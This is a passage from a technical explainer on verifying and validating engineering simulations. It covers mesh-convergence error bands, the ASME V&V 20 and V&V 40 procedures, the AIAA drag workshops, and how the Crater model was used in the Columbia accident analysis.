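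The band collapses because the formula divides by r^p − 1. On meshes that differ by a factor of two, an observed order of 4 instead of 2 raises this divisor from 3 to 15 and makes the band five times narrower. An observed order far above the formal one usually means that different error terms are partly cancelling, so the formula gives its narrowest bands when the power law describes the error poorly.

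Researchers have proposed several repairs. William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy use a factor of 1.25 if the observed order of a second-order code is between 1.8 and 2.2, and 3 otherwise. Xing and Stern vary the factor continuously with P, the observed order divided by the formal order. Their factor is 2.45 − 0.85P when P is at most 1, and 16.4P − 14.8 above that, which gives 1.6 at the formal order and 4.9 when the observed order is 20% above it. The earlier correction-factor method of Stern and colleagues also varies the factor but starts from 1.1. Luís Eça and Martin Hoekstra fit a curve by least squares to four or more meshes and add the scatter around the curve to the band.

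The table applies these rules to NASA's inlet and gives the share of cases in which each band contained the true error.

| Method | Band for the inlet | Coverage, Xing and Stern | Coverage, Phillips and Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's estimate, formal order, no safety factor | 0.067% | – | 49.8% |
| GCI, factor 1.25, observed order | 0.103% | 83.9% | 92.6% (order averaged over the flow) |
| Correction factor | 0.113% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
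| Xing and Stern's variable factor | 0.139% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GCI, factor 3, formal order | 0.202% | – | 95.2% |
| Oberkampf and Roy's rule | 0.247% | – | 95.8% |
| Least squares, 2010 version | needs a fourth mesh | – | 97.0% |

Xing and Stern raised their method's coefficients until every sample reached 95% coverage, so the 97% they report for it reflects calibration on the same data and is not a fair test. Phillips and Roy's result is better evidence because it comes from other flows and codes. But points in the same flow share much of their error, so the 1.6 million estimates amount to far fewer independent trials. All their test flows were also smooth, and coverage could be worse for a flow with shocks.

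The inlet also shows how arbitrary a sharp threshold can be. Its observed order of 1.786 is just outside Oberkampf and Roy's range. At 1.80, their rule would have given a band of 0.084% instead of 0.247%. Least squares avoids relying on a single set of three meshes, but Phillips and Roy found that it overestimated errors considerably more than the other methods did. Xing and Stern object that a fourth mesh often takes too much computation and that least squares accepts diverging sequences.

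Researchers also disagree about which order to put in the formula. Standard practice with three meshes is to use the observed order. Atkins argues for the formal order, because outside the asymptotic range the observed order swings widely and can make the error estimate wrong by orders of magnitude. Phillips and Roy's data support him, since the formal order gave the most accurate estimates of the error itself. The observed order is probably more useful as a warning than as an input to the formula, although some problems have a true order below the formal one.

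### Shocks, corners and unfinished iteration

A shock is one such problem. Roy (2003), in *Grid Convergence Error Analysis for Mixed-Order Numerical Schemes*, simulated nitrogen flowing at Mach 8 over a round-nosed cone, on eight meshes from 8×6 to 1024×512 cells. The code is second-order in smooth flow, which Roy confirmed on a nozzle, but near a shock it switches to a first-order formula to prevent false oscillations. The resulting error travels downstream, so the error behind the shock has a first-order part and a second-order part, g1 h + g2 h².

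The h² term dominated on the coarse meshes, so the pressure errors shrank at second order. Convergence slowed to first order on the finer meshes, where the h term dominated. An engineer who could run only the coarse meshes would have seen the expected order and had no sign that it would drop with further refinement.

Near the nose, g1 and g2 had opposite signs. The surface pressure fell as Roy refined the mesh, reached a minimum when the spacing was about 16 times the finest, and then rose. The total drag also reversed direction, at about 32 times the finest spacing. Roy then applied the three-mesh formula at each point on the surface, using the pressures from the three finest meshes. The observed orders ranged from large negative values to 8, and at some points the formula had no solution.

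Cancellation of this kind can make the error band far too narrow. For example, an error of −h + h²/20, in arbitrary units, is −4.8, −3.2 and 19.2 at h = 8, 16 and 32. The results fall steadily as the mesh gets finer, and the change between meshes shrinks from 22.4 to 1.6, which looks like good convergence. The observed order is 3.8 and the GCI formula gives a band of ±0.15, but the true error on the finest mesh is −4.8.

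Roy fit both terms, using three meshes to find f0, g1 and g2. This gave the best estimates where the pressure changed direction, but first-order extrapolation was better elsewhere. Even on the finest mesh, the error reached about 1.4% at the point where the round nose meets the straight cone and the surface curvature jumps.

Sharp corners cause a different difficulty. When heat flows steadily through an L-shaped plate, the temperature near the inside corner varies as the two-thirds power of the distance from the corner, so the heat flux grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The largest flux on the mesh rises by about 26% every time the spacing halves, and it never converges because the exact answer is infinite. The corner of Sleipner's tricell caused the same kind of difficulty.

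Averages over the whole plate do converge, but on a uniform mesh their order is typically about 4/3 instead of 2. If an engineer assumes second order and halves the spacing, Richardson's formula divides the change by 3 instead of about 1.5, so the estimated error is about half what it should be. A safety factor of 3 would cover this mistake. Smaller cells around the corner can restore the usual order.

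Some sequences of results go up and then down as the mesh is refined, and the formula for the order p then requires the logarithm of a negative number. A common procedure uses that number's absolute value instead. Atkins recommends accepting that the data are not asymptotic and that the calculated order is invalid. Phillips and Roy needed a band at every point, so they set p to 0.5 in these cases, which makes the band much wider.

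Two recent papers are rightly cautious about the GCI. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), a reactor study, uses it only as a rough indicator because the last refinement changed one result more than the previous one had. *Numerical Verification Limits of Asymmetric Intrastromal Hydrogel Reinforcement for Decentered Keratoconus* (2026) compares two positions for an implant in a misshapen cornea. One position looked 1.73% better on the finest mesh, but the calculated displacements had changed by about 20% from the previous mesh and showed no sign of levelling off. The paper calls it misleading to extrapolate from such numbers or to quote a GCI. The mesh error would have to be well below 1.73% to show which position is better.

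A small iteration error can distort the error estimate more than its size suggests, because the method relies on small differences between results. Suppose the solver for NASA's fine mesh had stopped early and returned 0.97020 instead of 0.97050, an error of only 0.03%. The observed order would rise from 1.79 to 2.03, almost exactly the theoretical value. The GCI would shrink by a third to 0.070%, and the new band would end at 0.97088, below the 0.97130 extrapolated from the properly converged results. Roy avoided the problem by iterating until the imbalance in the discrete equations had fallen by about 14 orders of magnitude, to the limit of machine precision. Few industrial calculations go that far. Precision also limits how far a mesh can usefully be refined, because rounding errors eventually exceed the discretisation error.

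### When codes converge to different answers

A mesh study estimates how far a result is from the value the program converges to, which may not be the solution of the intended equations. The faulty string program from the previous section, whose second difference was 1% too large, converges at an observed order of 2.04. Its result at h = 1/16 is 0.9933 with a GCI band of ±0.0039, and the true answer, 1, lies well outside that band. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) reports the same failure in two deliberately faulty models of a medical electrode, whose narrow GCI bands surrounded the wrong values.

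Atkins examined a subtler case involving three respected codes: CFL3D and FUN3D from NASA, and TAU from the German aerospace centre DLR. All are formally second-order, and earlier tests had confirmed that order on smooth flows. Each had simulated air flowing past a standard wing section, the NACA 0012, at an angle of 10 degrees, with the same turbulence model and family of meshes. Each mesh had half the spacing of the one before. FUN3D and TAU used seven meshes, and CFL3D used the six finest.

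To find where the asymptotic range began, Atkins fitted a longer series, with terms in h², h³ and higher powers, to the results from all the meshes at once. He then found the spacing at which one of the later terms became as large as the h² term. The range can only include meshes finer than that.

| | CFL3D | FUN3D | TAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed order, total drag | about 2 | about 2 | about 2 |
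| Observed order, friction drag (three finest meshes) | about 3.0 | about 1.0 | about 1.7 |
| Observed order, lift (three finest meshes) | about 2 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Upper limit of asymptotic range, total drag (finest spacing = 1) | 7.4 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Upper limit, friction drag | 2.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Upper limit, lift | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Extrapolated lift coefficient | 1.09090 | 1.09103 | 1.09104 |

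Total drag converged almost perfectly, but only because the errors in pressure drag were much larger than those in friction drag, which converged at three different rates. For lift, the three finest meshes gave the expected order of 2 in every code, but according to the fit to more meshes, even the finest was outside the asymptotic range. Each quantity of interest therefore has its own asymptotic range, even on the same mesh and in the same code. A good convergence study of drag does not show that the lift from the same run is reliable.

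The extrapolated lift from CFL3D differs from the other two by about 0.00013, or about 0.01% of the lift. This is too small to matter to anyone designing a wing, but considerably larger than the estimated mesh error. If all three programs solve the same equations, their limits should coincide. The other two agree closely, but as the NPARC Alliance writes elsewhere, "verification is not a democratic activity", and their agreement does not show that CFL3D is wrong.

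### Turbulence and chaos

Turbulent flows contain eddies of many sizes, and the smallest are usually far too small for any practical mesh to resolve. Large-eddy simulation calculates the large eddies and uses a formula to represent the effect of those smaller than a chosen size, called the filter width. In most programs, the filter width depends on the mesh spacing. Refining the mesh therefore changes the equations as well as solving them more accurately, because the program now calculates some eddies that the formula used to represent.

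This breaks Richardson's assumption that f stays fixed as the mesh is refined. The total error f_h − y is the sum of the numerical error, f_h − f, and the modelling error, f − y. Because f now changes with every mesh, the two errors change together, may partly cancel, and need not follow any single power of h. Engineers can separate them by holding the filter width fixed while refining the mesh, which gives the numerical error for that filter, and then varying the filter to see how much the model affects the result. This takes far more computation, because the mesh has to become much finer than the filter. If the filter keeps shrinking with the mesh, the simulation should eventually resolve every eddy and the formula should no longer affect the result, but few practical calculations get close.

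Lockard gives two examples from aircraft noise research. The first is a simulation of two cylinders, one behind the other, on meshes of 1.35, 10.1 and 78.3 million points. Away from the cylinders, the numerical scheme damped the smallest eddies without an explicit filter, so a normal order of convergence was possible. The drag on the front cylinder had an observed order of 0.175 and a GCI of 22%, while the fluctuations in its lift had an order of 0.115 and a GCI of 1,070%. The rear cylinder's drag looked much better, with an order of 1.85 and a GCI of 2.7%. But the rear cylinder sits in the wake of the front one, and Lockard argues that its flow cannot have converged if the flow upstream has not.

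The second example was an aircraft's nose landing gear, simulated on meshes of up to 71 million points with a filter width that did change with the spacing. On one family of meshes, the two average forces had observed orders of 2.42 and 2.19, close to the formal order of 2. Lockard calls this "almost undoubtedly fortuitous", because even the finest mesh did not resolve some thin layers in the flow. A second family of meshes gave no usable order for either force. Agreement with the formal order on three meshes is better evidence than the ratio check, but it can still happen by luck. Lockard cites the third Lisbon workshop on verification, which concluded that it is safest to assume data are not in the asymptotic range.

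Finer meshes often require more computing power than is available. Halving the spacing in three dimensions and in time multiplies the work by 16, and doing so twice multiplies it by 256. Lockard doubts that faster computers alone will solve the problem soon.

Turbulence is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two flows grow exponentially until the flows have nothing in common in their details. Let a numerical disturbance start at C h^p and grow as e^(λt). It reaches a tolerance ε at the time

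t = (1/λ) ln(ε / (C h^p)).

Halving h extends the accurate period by p ln 2 / λ, however small h already is. In Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of convection, λ is about 0.9, so halving the time step of a second-order method gains about 1.5 time units, roughly two loops of the trajectory. The result at any fixed time still converges, as expected from the Lax theorem, but the constant in front of h^p grows exponentially with that time, so no practical mesh will be fine enough for a long simulation.

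Engineers therefore look for convergence in statistics such as average drag or the typical size of its fluctuations. They generally assume that small numerical disturbances leave long-run averages nearly unchanged. Mathematicians have proved this for some idealised chaotic systems but not for turbulent flow in general.

Averages also have sampling error. Suppose the drag fluctuates around its mean with a standard deviation of 10%. An average over 100 independent samples then has a standard error of 1%, and reducing this to 0.1% takes 10,000 samples. If refining the mesh changes the true average by 0.3%, a comparison using 100 samples per mesh will mostly measure noise, and the formula for p will treat that noise as an effect of the mesh. By symmetry, the average lift on Lockard's cylinders should be zero, so the simulation's nonzero value partly reflected how briefly it had run.

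A refinement study of a chaotic flow therefore needs to estimate the uncertainty from sampling as well as from the mesh, with enough samples to distinguish differences between meshes from sampling noise. Even then, it supports claims only about averages and frequencies. An engineer could use it to estimate how often a gust load exceeds some limit, but not to predict whether the load will exceed that limit at a particular moment late in the simulation.

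## Comparing a simulation with measurements

Refining the mesh shows how far a result is from the value the program converges to. Engineers need an experiment to find out whether that value is close to the real one. But experiments and simulation inputs have errors too, so the gap between a computed and a measured value combines several errors. Engineers have a standard way to estimate how much of the gap comes from the model.

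### Estimating the error of the model

The usual procedure comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. Let S be the simulated value of a quantity of interest, D the measured value and y the true value. Then

S = y + δ_model + δ_num + δ_input,

D = y + δ_D.

Here δ_num is the numerical error, δ_input the error from wrong inputs and δ_D the measurement error. The model error, δ_model, is the part of the earlier modelling error f − y that would remain if every input were right. Subtracting the two lines removes the unknown y and gives the comparison error:

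E = S − D = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D.

An engineer knows E exactly. She does not know the errors on the right, but she can estimate a standard uncertainty for each of the last three, meaning the standard deviation of the values it might plausibly take. If those errors are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The model error should then lie in the interval E ± k·u_val. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, k = 2 gives about 95% confidence.

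The numerical part, u_num, comes from a mesh study, often through the GCI. The experimenters supply u_D. The analyst estimates u_input by changing the uncertain inputs and rerunning the simulation. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, simulated a wing section whose angle to the wind was known only to within 0.2 degrees. They built extra meshes with the section tilted 0.2 degrees either way and used the change in lift and drag to estimate u_input.

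NASA's supersonic inlet can serve as an example, with invented measurements. The finest mesh gave a pressure recovery of 0.9705, with a GCI band of ±0.0010. If this is treated as a 95% band, it corresponds to u_num = 0.0005. Suppose a wind tunnel measures 0.9650 with u_D = 0.002, and uncertainty about the incoming flow gives u_input = 0.001.

1. The comparison error is E = 0.9705 − 0.9650 = 0.0055.
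2. The validation uncertainty is √(0.0005² + 0.001² + 0.002²) = 0.0023.
3. With k = 2, the model error lies between 0.0009 and 0.0101.

The model therefore overestimates the pressure recovery by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The measurement contributes about three quarters of u_val² and the mesh only a twentieth, so a better experiment would narrow the interval but a finer mesh would hardly change it.

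Suppose the wind tunnel is five times noisier, with u_D = 0.010, but the measured value is still 0.9650. The validation uncertainty u_val rises to 0.0101, and the interval runs from −0.0146 to 0.0256. An engineer could report that simulation and experiment agree within the uncertainty, although the model is no better than before and could be wrong by 2.5 percentage points. A coarse mesh or badly known inputs would also raise u_val, so a claim of agreement means little unless the report gives that value.

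Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the standard's procedure estimates model error and is not a pass/fail test. Whether an error of one percentage point is acceptable depends on how the model will be used, so someone has to set the threshold for acceptable error separately. The estimate can also guide improvements to the model. The standard's example is a finned-tube heat exchanger, analysed first with a simple model and then with one that allows for imperfect heat flow across the joint between fin and tube.

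Most studies compare many values, and the errors in those values are often linked. If a wind tunnel model sits slightly crooked on its mount, every lift measurement will be off in the same direction, so nine measurements aren't nine independent tests. ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation*, a supplement to V&V 20, combines all the comparison errors into one number while allowing for shared uncertainties. The analyst divides that number by a reference value that depends on how many comparisons there are. A ratio below 1 means the differences are, overall, within the validation uncertainty, so a noisy experiment can also produce a ratio below 1.

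Sometimes nobody can work out u_val because the experimenters did not record enough. A simulation that calculates individual eddies requires data on how the incoming flow varied from moment to moment, and Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Verification and Validation* that experiments often do not supply this. Roache rejects experimenters' complaints that simulations demand too much data. He argues that if a quantity affects the flow and nobody measured it, the experiment was uncontrolled, whether or not anyone meant to simulate it.

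### Keeping the test data separate

V&V 20 provides no useful information about a model if its developers have already adjusted it to match D. In the extreme case, a curve with ten free coefficients can pass through any ten measurements, which makes every E zero.

Even when a model has fewer coefficients than measurements, fitting them makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is linear in its k coefficients, has the right form, and is fitted by least squares to n measurements with independent noise of variance σ². The expected mean squared mismatch is σ²(1 − k/n) at the fitted points and σ²(1 + k/n) for new measurements under the same conditions. With six coefficients and ten measurements, these are 0.4σ² and 1.6σ², so the squared error is four times as large on new measurements. If the form of the model is wrong, the fitted coefficients may also compensate for some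 of the model error, just as they can for mesh error.

This is why ASME reserves the word "prediction" for outputs whose corresponding measurements were not used to develop the model. This is hard to guarantee, because an analyst who knows the measured drag can try three turbulence models and two meshes and report the combination that comes closest. She has then used the data to choose the model, even though she fitted no coefficients to it.

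In a blind exercise, analysts submit their results before they see the measurements. The AIAA's Drag Prediction Workshops, in which teams simulate the same airliner shape with their own codes, have sometimes worked this way. For the fourth workshop, in June 2009, every team submitted its results before the wind tunnel tests began in January 2010. Morrison's *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Fifth AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* reports that about an eighth of the solutions were statistical outliers. Among the rest, the spread in drag as a share of total drag was virtually the same as at the second and third workshops, and larger than aircraft designers wanted. Teams at the second workshop could already look up the measured values, so seeing the measurements does not seem to have made the codes agree more closely, though the comparison is loose because the workshops used different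 aircraft.

### Building up from components

A whole aircraft or reactor is expensive to test, and a mismatch in a whole-system test is hard to trace to its cause. Engineers therefore validate a model in stages. For an aircraft, they might begin with flow over a flat plate, then move on to a wing section, a whole wing, a wing attached to a fuselage, and finally an aircraft in flight. The simple experiments are easy to control and repeat, so u_input and u_D are small. Tests of more complete systems are rarer, and their conditions are less certain.

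A simulation that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next, because joining parts creates effects that neither part has alone. The third Drag Prediction Workshop included both isolated wings and a wing-fuselage combination. Morrison reports that none of the solutions for the isolated wings were outliers, but roughly 20% of those for the combination were. At the second workshop, the air separated from the surface where the wing met the fuselage, which no test of an isolated wing could have revealed. Published validations often stop at a low stage. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) observes that they tend to concentrate on a stylised benchmark.

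At every stage, the strength of the evidence depends on which quantities are measured. Fusion researchers rank quantities by how many other effects combine to determine each one, an ordering that *Validation in Fusion Research* (2008) calls a primacy hierarchy. On a wing, the pressure at a single point would rank near the bottom and total drag near the top. A model can get total drag right because its pressure drag is too high and its friction drag too low, so matching drag alone is weaker evidence than matching both drag and the pressures that produce it.

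### The spread between codes

Teams that simulate the same thing can get very different results. Pereira and colleagues collected published values for the average drag coefficient of a circular cylinder at one standard flow condition, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. More detailed turbulence models did not consistently narrow the range.

The organisers of the fifth Drag Prediction Workshop, in 2012, tried to find out how much of the spread comes from the mesh. They built a single family of six meshes for a wing and fuselage, with versions to suit different codes. Seventeen organisations submitted 44 solutions from 16 codes, and all but seven of the solutions used these meshes. Morrison set aside seven outliers and calculated the spread of the other solutions. Drag is given in counts (one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient), and the pitching moment measures the tendency of the nose to rise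 or drop.

| Cells, millions | Solutions | Median drag, counts | Standard deviation of drag, counts | Standard deviation of pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 28 | 267 | 9.8 | 0.0041 |
| 2.2 | 37 | 256 | 4.6 | 0.0039 |
| 5.1 | 37 | 253 | 3.2 | 0.0040 |
| 17 | 37 | 251 | 2.7 | 0.0042 |
| 41 | 29 | 250 | 2.3 | 0.0045 |
| 138 | 13 | 250 | 2.1 | 0.0049 |

The spread in drag fell from 9.8 counts to 2.1, or from about 4% of the total to under 1%. Only 13 solutions reached the finest mesh, so part of that fall could reflect which teams had the computing power. But the same 37 solutions appear in all three middle rows, and their spread still fell from 4.6 to 2.7 counts. The spread in pitching moment did not fall, and it grew slightly on the finest meshes. Morrison suspects that the turbulence models disagree more on finer meshes about where the air separates from the wing, but did not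 confirm this.

A designer who picked one of these codes would face a larger spread than the table shows, because Morrison had removed the outliers and several teams had corrected their results after comparing them at the workshop. Four of the outliers came from a single turbulence model that predicted more separated flow than the other models.

These figures compare codes only with each other, so they don't measure model error, and the codes can share a bias. At the seventh workshop, in 2022, almost all the drag results converged well with mesh refinement near cruising conditions. But Tinoco and Keye show in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* that the simulations predicted too much lift near the trailing edge of the outer wing, compared with wind tunnel data. This made the predicted pitching moment too strongly nose-down. They rule out errors in the geometry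 as the cause. Averaging the codes' results would not have removed this bias, and it would have gone unnoticed without the wind tunnel data because the codes agreed.

At steeper angles, where shock waves separate the air from the wing, the codes also disagreed with each other. Tinoco and Keye warn that how the pitching moment behaves at these angles matters for safety. A few solutions matched the measurements very well, but nobody could explain why, since the simulations assumed steady flow and the real flow was unsteady. Without an explanation, an engineer cannot tell whether those codes would do well on another wing. The AIAA scheduled an eighth workshop for June 2026, with a working group called "Source of Scatter".

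### From tested conditions to conditions of use

V&V 20 estimates the model error where there is a measurement, but engineers mostly use simulations where there is none. They have to estimate the error at new conditions from the errors at the tested ones.

One approach is to fit a curve to the known errors. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus did this for their wing section, using six angles between −1 and 9 degrees to estimate the model error at 0, 4 and 8 degrees. They also had measurements at those three angles to check the estimates. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes a more elaborate statistical version that treats the discrepancy between model and reality as an unknown function and can make predictions in domains without observations.

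These methods are much more reliable between test points than beyond them. Suppose a model's error is 1%, 2% and 4% at wind speeds of 10, 20 and 30 metres per second. A quadratic curve and a rule that the error doubles every 10 metres per second both fit these values exactly. At 25 metres per second, the curve gives an error of 2.9% and the doubling rule gives 2.8%. At 60 metres per second, they give 16% and 32%, and the three values are not enough to determine which is right, or whether some new effect makes both wrong.

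A model can be tested under conditions far from those it is meant to predict. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers calibrate it on the speed of the glacier's surface, validate it on a decade of changes in the line where the ice begins to float, and then use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. Each step involves more complicated processes and less data.

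Slides from Sandia National Laboratories distinguish "traveling" uncertainties, which are intrinsic to the model and carry over to a new use, from those that do not. For example, uncertainty about a material property in the model travels. Noise in the test laboratory's thermometer presumably does not, but it limits how accurately anyone can estimate the model error, which does travel.

Where there is no experiment, Pereira and colleagues propose a substitute based on the two-step refinement described earlier for turbulence, which keeps the turbulence formula fixed while the mesh gets finer. They reduce the formula's share of the turbulent energy step by step, so that the results move towards those of the full equations of fluid flow, which serve as the reference. Roache would call this "justification" rather than validation, because it shows that simplified equations reproduce fuller ones,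 but not that the fuller ones describe the real system.

### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the wing could survive re-entry. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) gives it in its 2003 report:

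p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula began as a 1966 equation for micrometeoroids, and engineers adapted it using tests with small pieces of ice and foam.

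| | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter, inches | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume, cubic inches | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the validated range, but its diameter was three times the limit. Its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece by the board's best estimate, and 640 times by the largest estimate engineers used during the flight.

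Crater predicted severe damage. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), Boeing's briefing of 23 January, lists nine combinations of location and tile type. In six of them the predicted depth exceeded the thickness of the tile, and in one it was 4.7 inches for a tile less than 3 inches thick. The engineers discounted these results because they regarded Crater as conservative, since it had overestimated the damage in the small tests, and because it did not account for a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. The briefing acknowledged that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", but still concluded that a safe return was indicated, subject to an unfinished thermal analysis.

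Calling a prediction "conservative" is a claim about the sign of the model error, and the engineers had evidence for that claim only for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. They also knew little about the input error. In the same briefing, raising the impact angle of an earlier foam strike from 3.2 to 5.2 degrees tripled the predicted depth, from 0.53 to 1.60 inches.

The engineers were right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam blocks of about 850 to 1,800 cubic inches at tiles, and *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System* reports very little damage. But the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels. Crater was not intended for those panels, as board member Sally Ride told reporters. The engineers had assessed them with a similar formula based on ice impacts, and had no tests of foam against a panel. The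 formula predicted that an impact at 20 degrees would penetrate 0.28 inches, enough to go through a panel 0.233 inches thick. The team's only scenario for a strike on the panels had an angle of 21 degrees. They concluded that foam, being softer and less dense than ice, would not penetrate.

In July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a panel at 237 metres per second. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that the foam punched a hole about 400 millimetres across. A similar breach had let hot gas into Columbia's wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The board found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for assessing debris damage, according to its findings published by Spaceflight Now.

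A better model might not have changed the outcome. According to CAIB, shuttle managers had said before any analysis began that the strike posed no safety issue, and they declined to request images of the wing. The analysts never fully explained their assumptions and uncertainties to those managers. Because there was so little relevant test data, a photograph of the damage would have been more informative than any calculation.

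### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

The argument mentioned earlier, that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, comes from Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They were concerned with models that governments use to make decisions, such as those that predict whether groundwater will carry radioactive waste out of a repository. They take "verify" to mean establishing truth, which they think is possible only in closed systems such as logic and mathematics, where conclusions follow from the premises, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs the properties of rock that nobody has drilled, and even its measured inputs depend on further assumptions.

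Agreement with observations does not show that a model is true, because another model might predict the same observations. Inferring that a model is true because its predicted well levels match the measured ones is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, water levels in a simple steady aquifer depend on the ratio of rainfall soaking in to the permeability of the rock. Doubling both leaves every level unchanged, so no number of well-level measurements could distinguish the two models. But the water flows twice as fast in the second model, so waste that reaches a river in 1,000 years according to the first arrives in 500 according to the second.

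Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model, meaning that they make it more probable. They think such models are mainly useful as heuristics that help scientists test their ideas and find out what to measure next. They worry that the public and officials will take "validated" to mean that a model is true.

The engineers reply that they claim only a degree of accuracy for a stated use, and the V&V 20 interval is one way to express that degree. Roache adds that nobody can validate a code, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. On this view, validation is close to what Oreskes and colleagues call confirmation, and much of the dispute is about terminology.

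The remaining disagreement is about using a simulation beyond the data. The engineers' definition works well for a wing that can be tested in a wind tunnel, but it is much less useful for a waste repository that must hold for 10,000 years, because nobody can measure the model's error over that period. A well-documented validation under today's conditions could then give false confidence, as Crater's record on small debris did.

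Later philosophers have mostly stopped asking whether models are true. Wendy Parker argues that scientists should instead test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A good match with past data supports adequacy only if an inadequate model would probably have failed to match. By that standard, matching the well levels is good evidence that a model is adequate for predicting well levels, but poor evidence that it is adequate for predicting when waste will arrive.

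Eric Winsberg, in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010), challenges the engineers' rule that verification must come before validation. He argues that modellers of complex systems often cannot justify their equations and their numerical methods separately. They adjust both together until the results look right, and they come to trust the combination. This fairly describes simulations whose turbulence formula changes with the mesh, and probably many climate models. It applies less to codes that pass an order test on a manufactured solution, since that test checks the numerical method without using measurements.

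## How standards and regulators decide whether to rely on a simulation

Mesh studies and validation experiments give estimates of a simulation's error, but someone still has to decide whether that error is small enough for the intended use. A 5% error may not matter if the simulation only helps engineers choose which version of a part to physically test, but it might if nobody will test the part at all. Several standards bodies and regulators have turned this idea into a procedure, and most start by asking how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

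### The steps of V&V 40

ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, is a standard for medical devices. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that the standard helps a team work out how rigorously to refine a mesh or run an experiment. It contains no instructions for doing either. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

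1. State the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that the model will help with. An example is whether extra screw holes would weaken a bone plate.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will do towards answering the question, and what other evidence (bench tests, animal studies, clinical records) will count alongside it.
3. Assess the model risk, by combining the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
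4. Set credibility goals in proportion to that risk. The standard lists factors such as discretisation error and the number of test samples, and gives each a ladder of grades.
5. Gather the evidence through code verification, solution verification (which the standard calls calculation verification) and validation.
6. Judge whether the evidence is relevant to the context of use and strong enough for it. If it is not, the team can do more work, improve the model or rely on it less.

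The team assesses model risk by rating influence and consequence as low, medium or high and finding the corresponding box on a grid. People sometimes describe this as influence times consequence, though nobody multiplies numbers.

Relevance can be the hardest part of the last step. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around a hip implant. A team might validate it with strain gauges on a synthetic bone in a test rig. But the context of use covers patients with different anatomies, bone quality and ways of walking, and good agreement in the rig provides little evidence of how well the model handles those differences.

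The team also has to decide how much disagreement with experiment it will accept. For blood flowing through a nozzle, where high shear stress can destroy red blood cells, *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* suggests comparing the model's error with the gap between the predicted stress and the stress that damages cells. Suppose cells break at 150 pascals. If the model predicts 50, an error of 20 still leaves the stress well below that threshold, but if it predicts 140, the same error could mean the cells break. The paper acknowledges that deciding whether a model is sufficiently validated is still often subjective.

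### One bone plate model in two uses

In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons use to hold a broken rib together. Their finite-element model simulates a standard test in which rollers bend the plate. They considered two ways a manufacturer might use the same model in an application to a regulator.

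| | Changing the number of holes | Adding pre-curved plates |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the change weaken the plate? | Can the model predict how the new shapes perform? |
| Other evidence on the new design | None | Bench tests |
| Influence of the model | High | Medium |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Medium | Medium |
| Acceptable difference from tests | Under 5% | Under 10% |
| Outcome | Predicted effect under 0.2% | Differences within 10% |

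In both uses, a plate that fails could mean another operation for the patient, so the consequence is the same and only the influence differs. Park and Lee applied one set of credibility goals, strict enough for the riskier use, to both, so the main practical difference was the acceptance threshold.

They validated the model on the existing flat plate with four usable specimens. In the table of main results, the third column gives the difference divided by the validation uncertainty, which they expanded by a factor of 1.73. The last column adds that uncertainty to the difference to show how large the model error could plausibly be.

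| Quantity | Difference from tests | Ratio to expanded uncertainty | Largest plausible model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending stiffness | 2.2% | 0.69 | 5.4% |
| Yield force | 2.8% | 0.87 | 6.1% |
| Bending strength | 2.8% | 1.18 | 5.2% |
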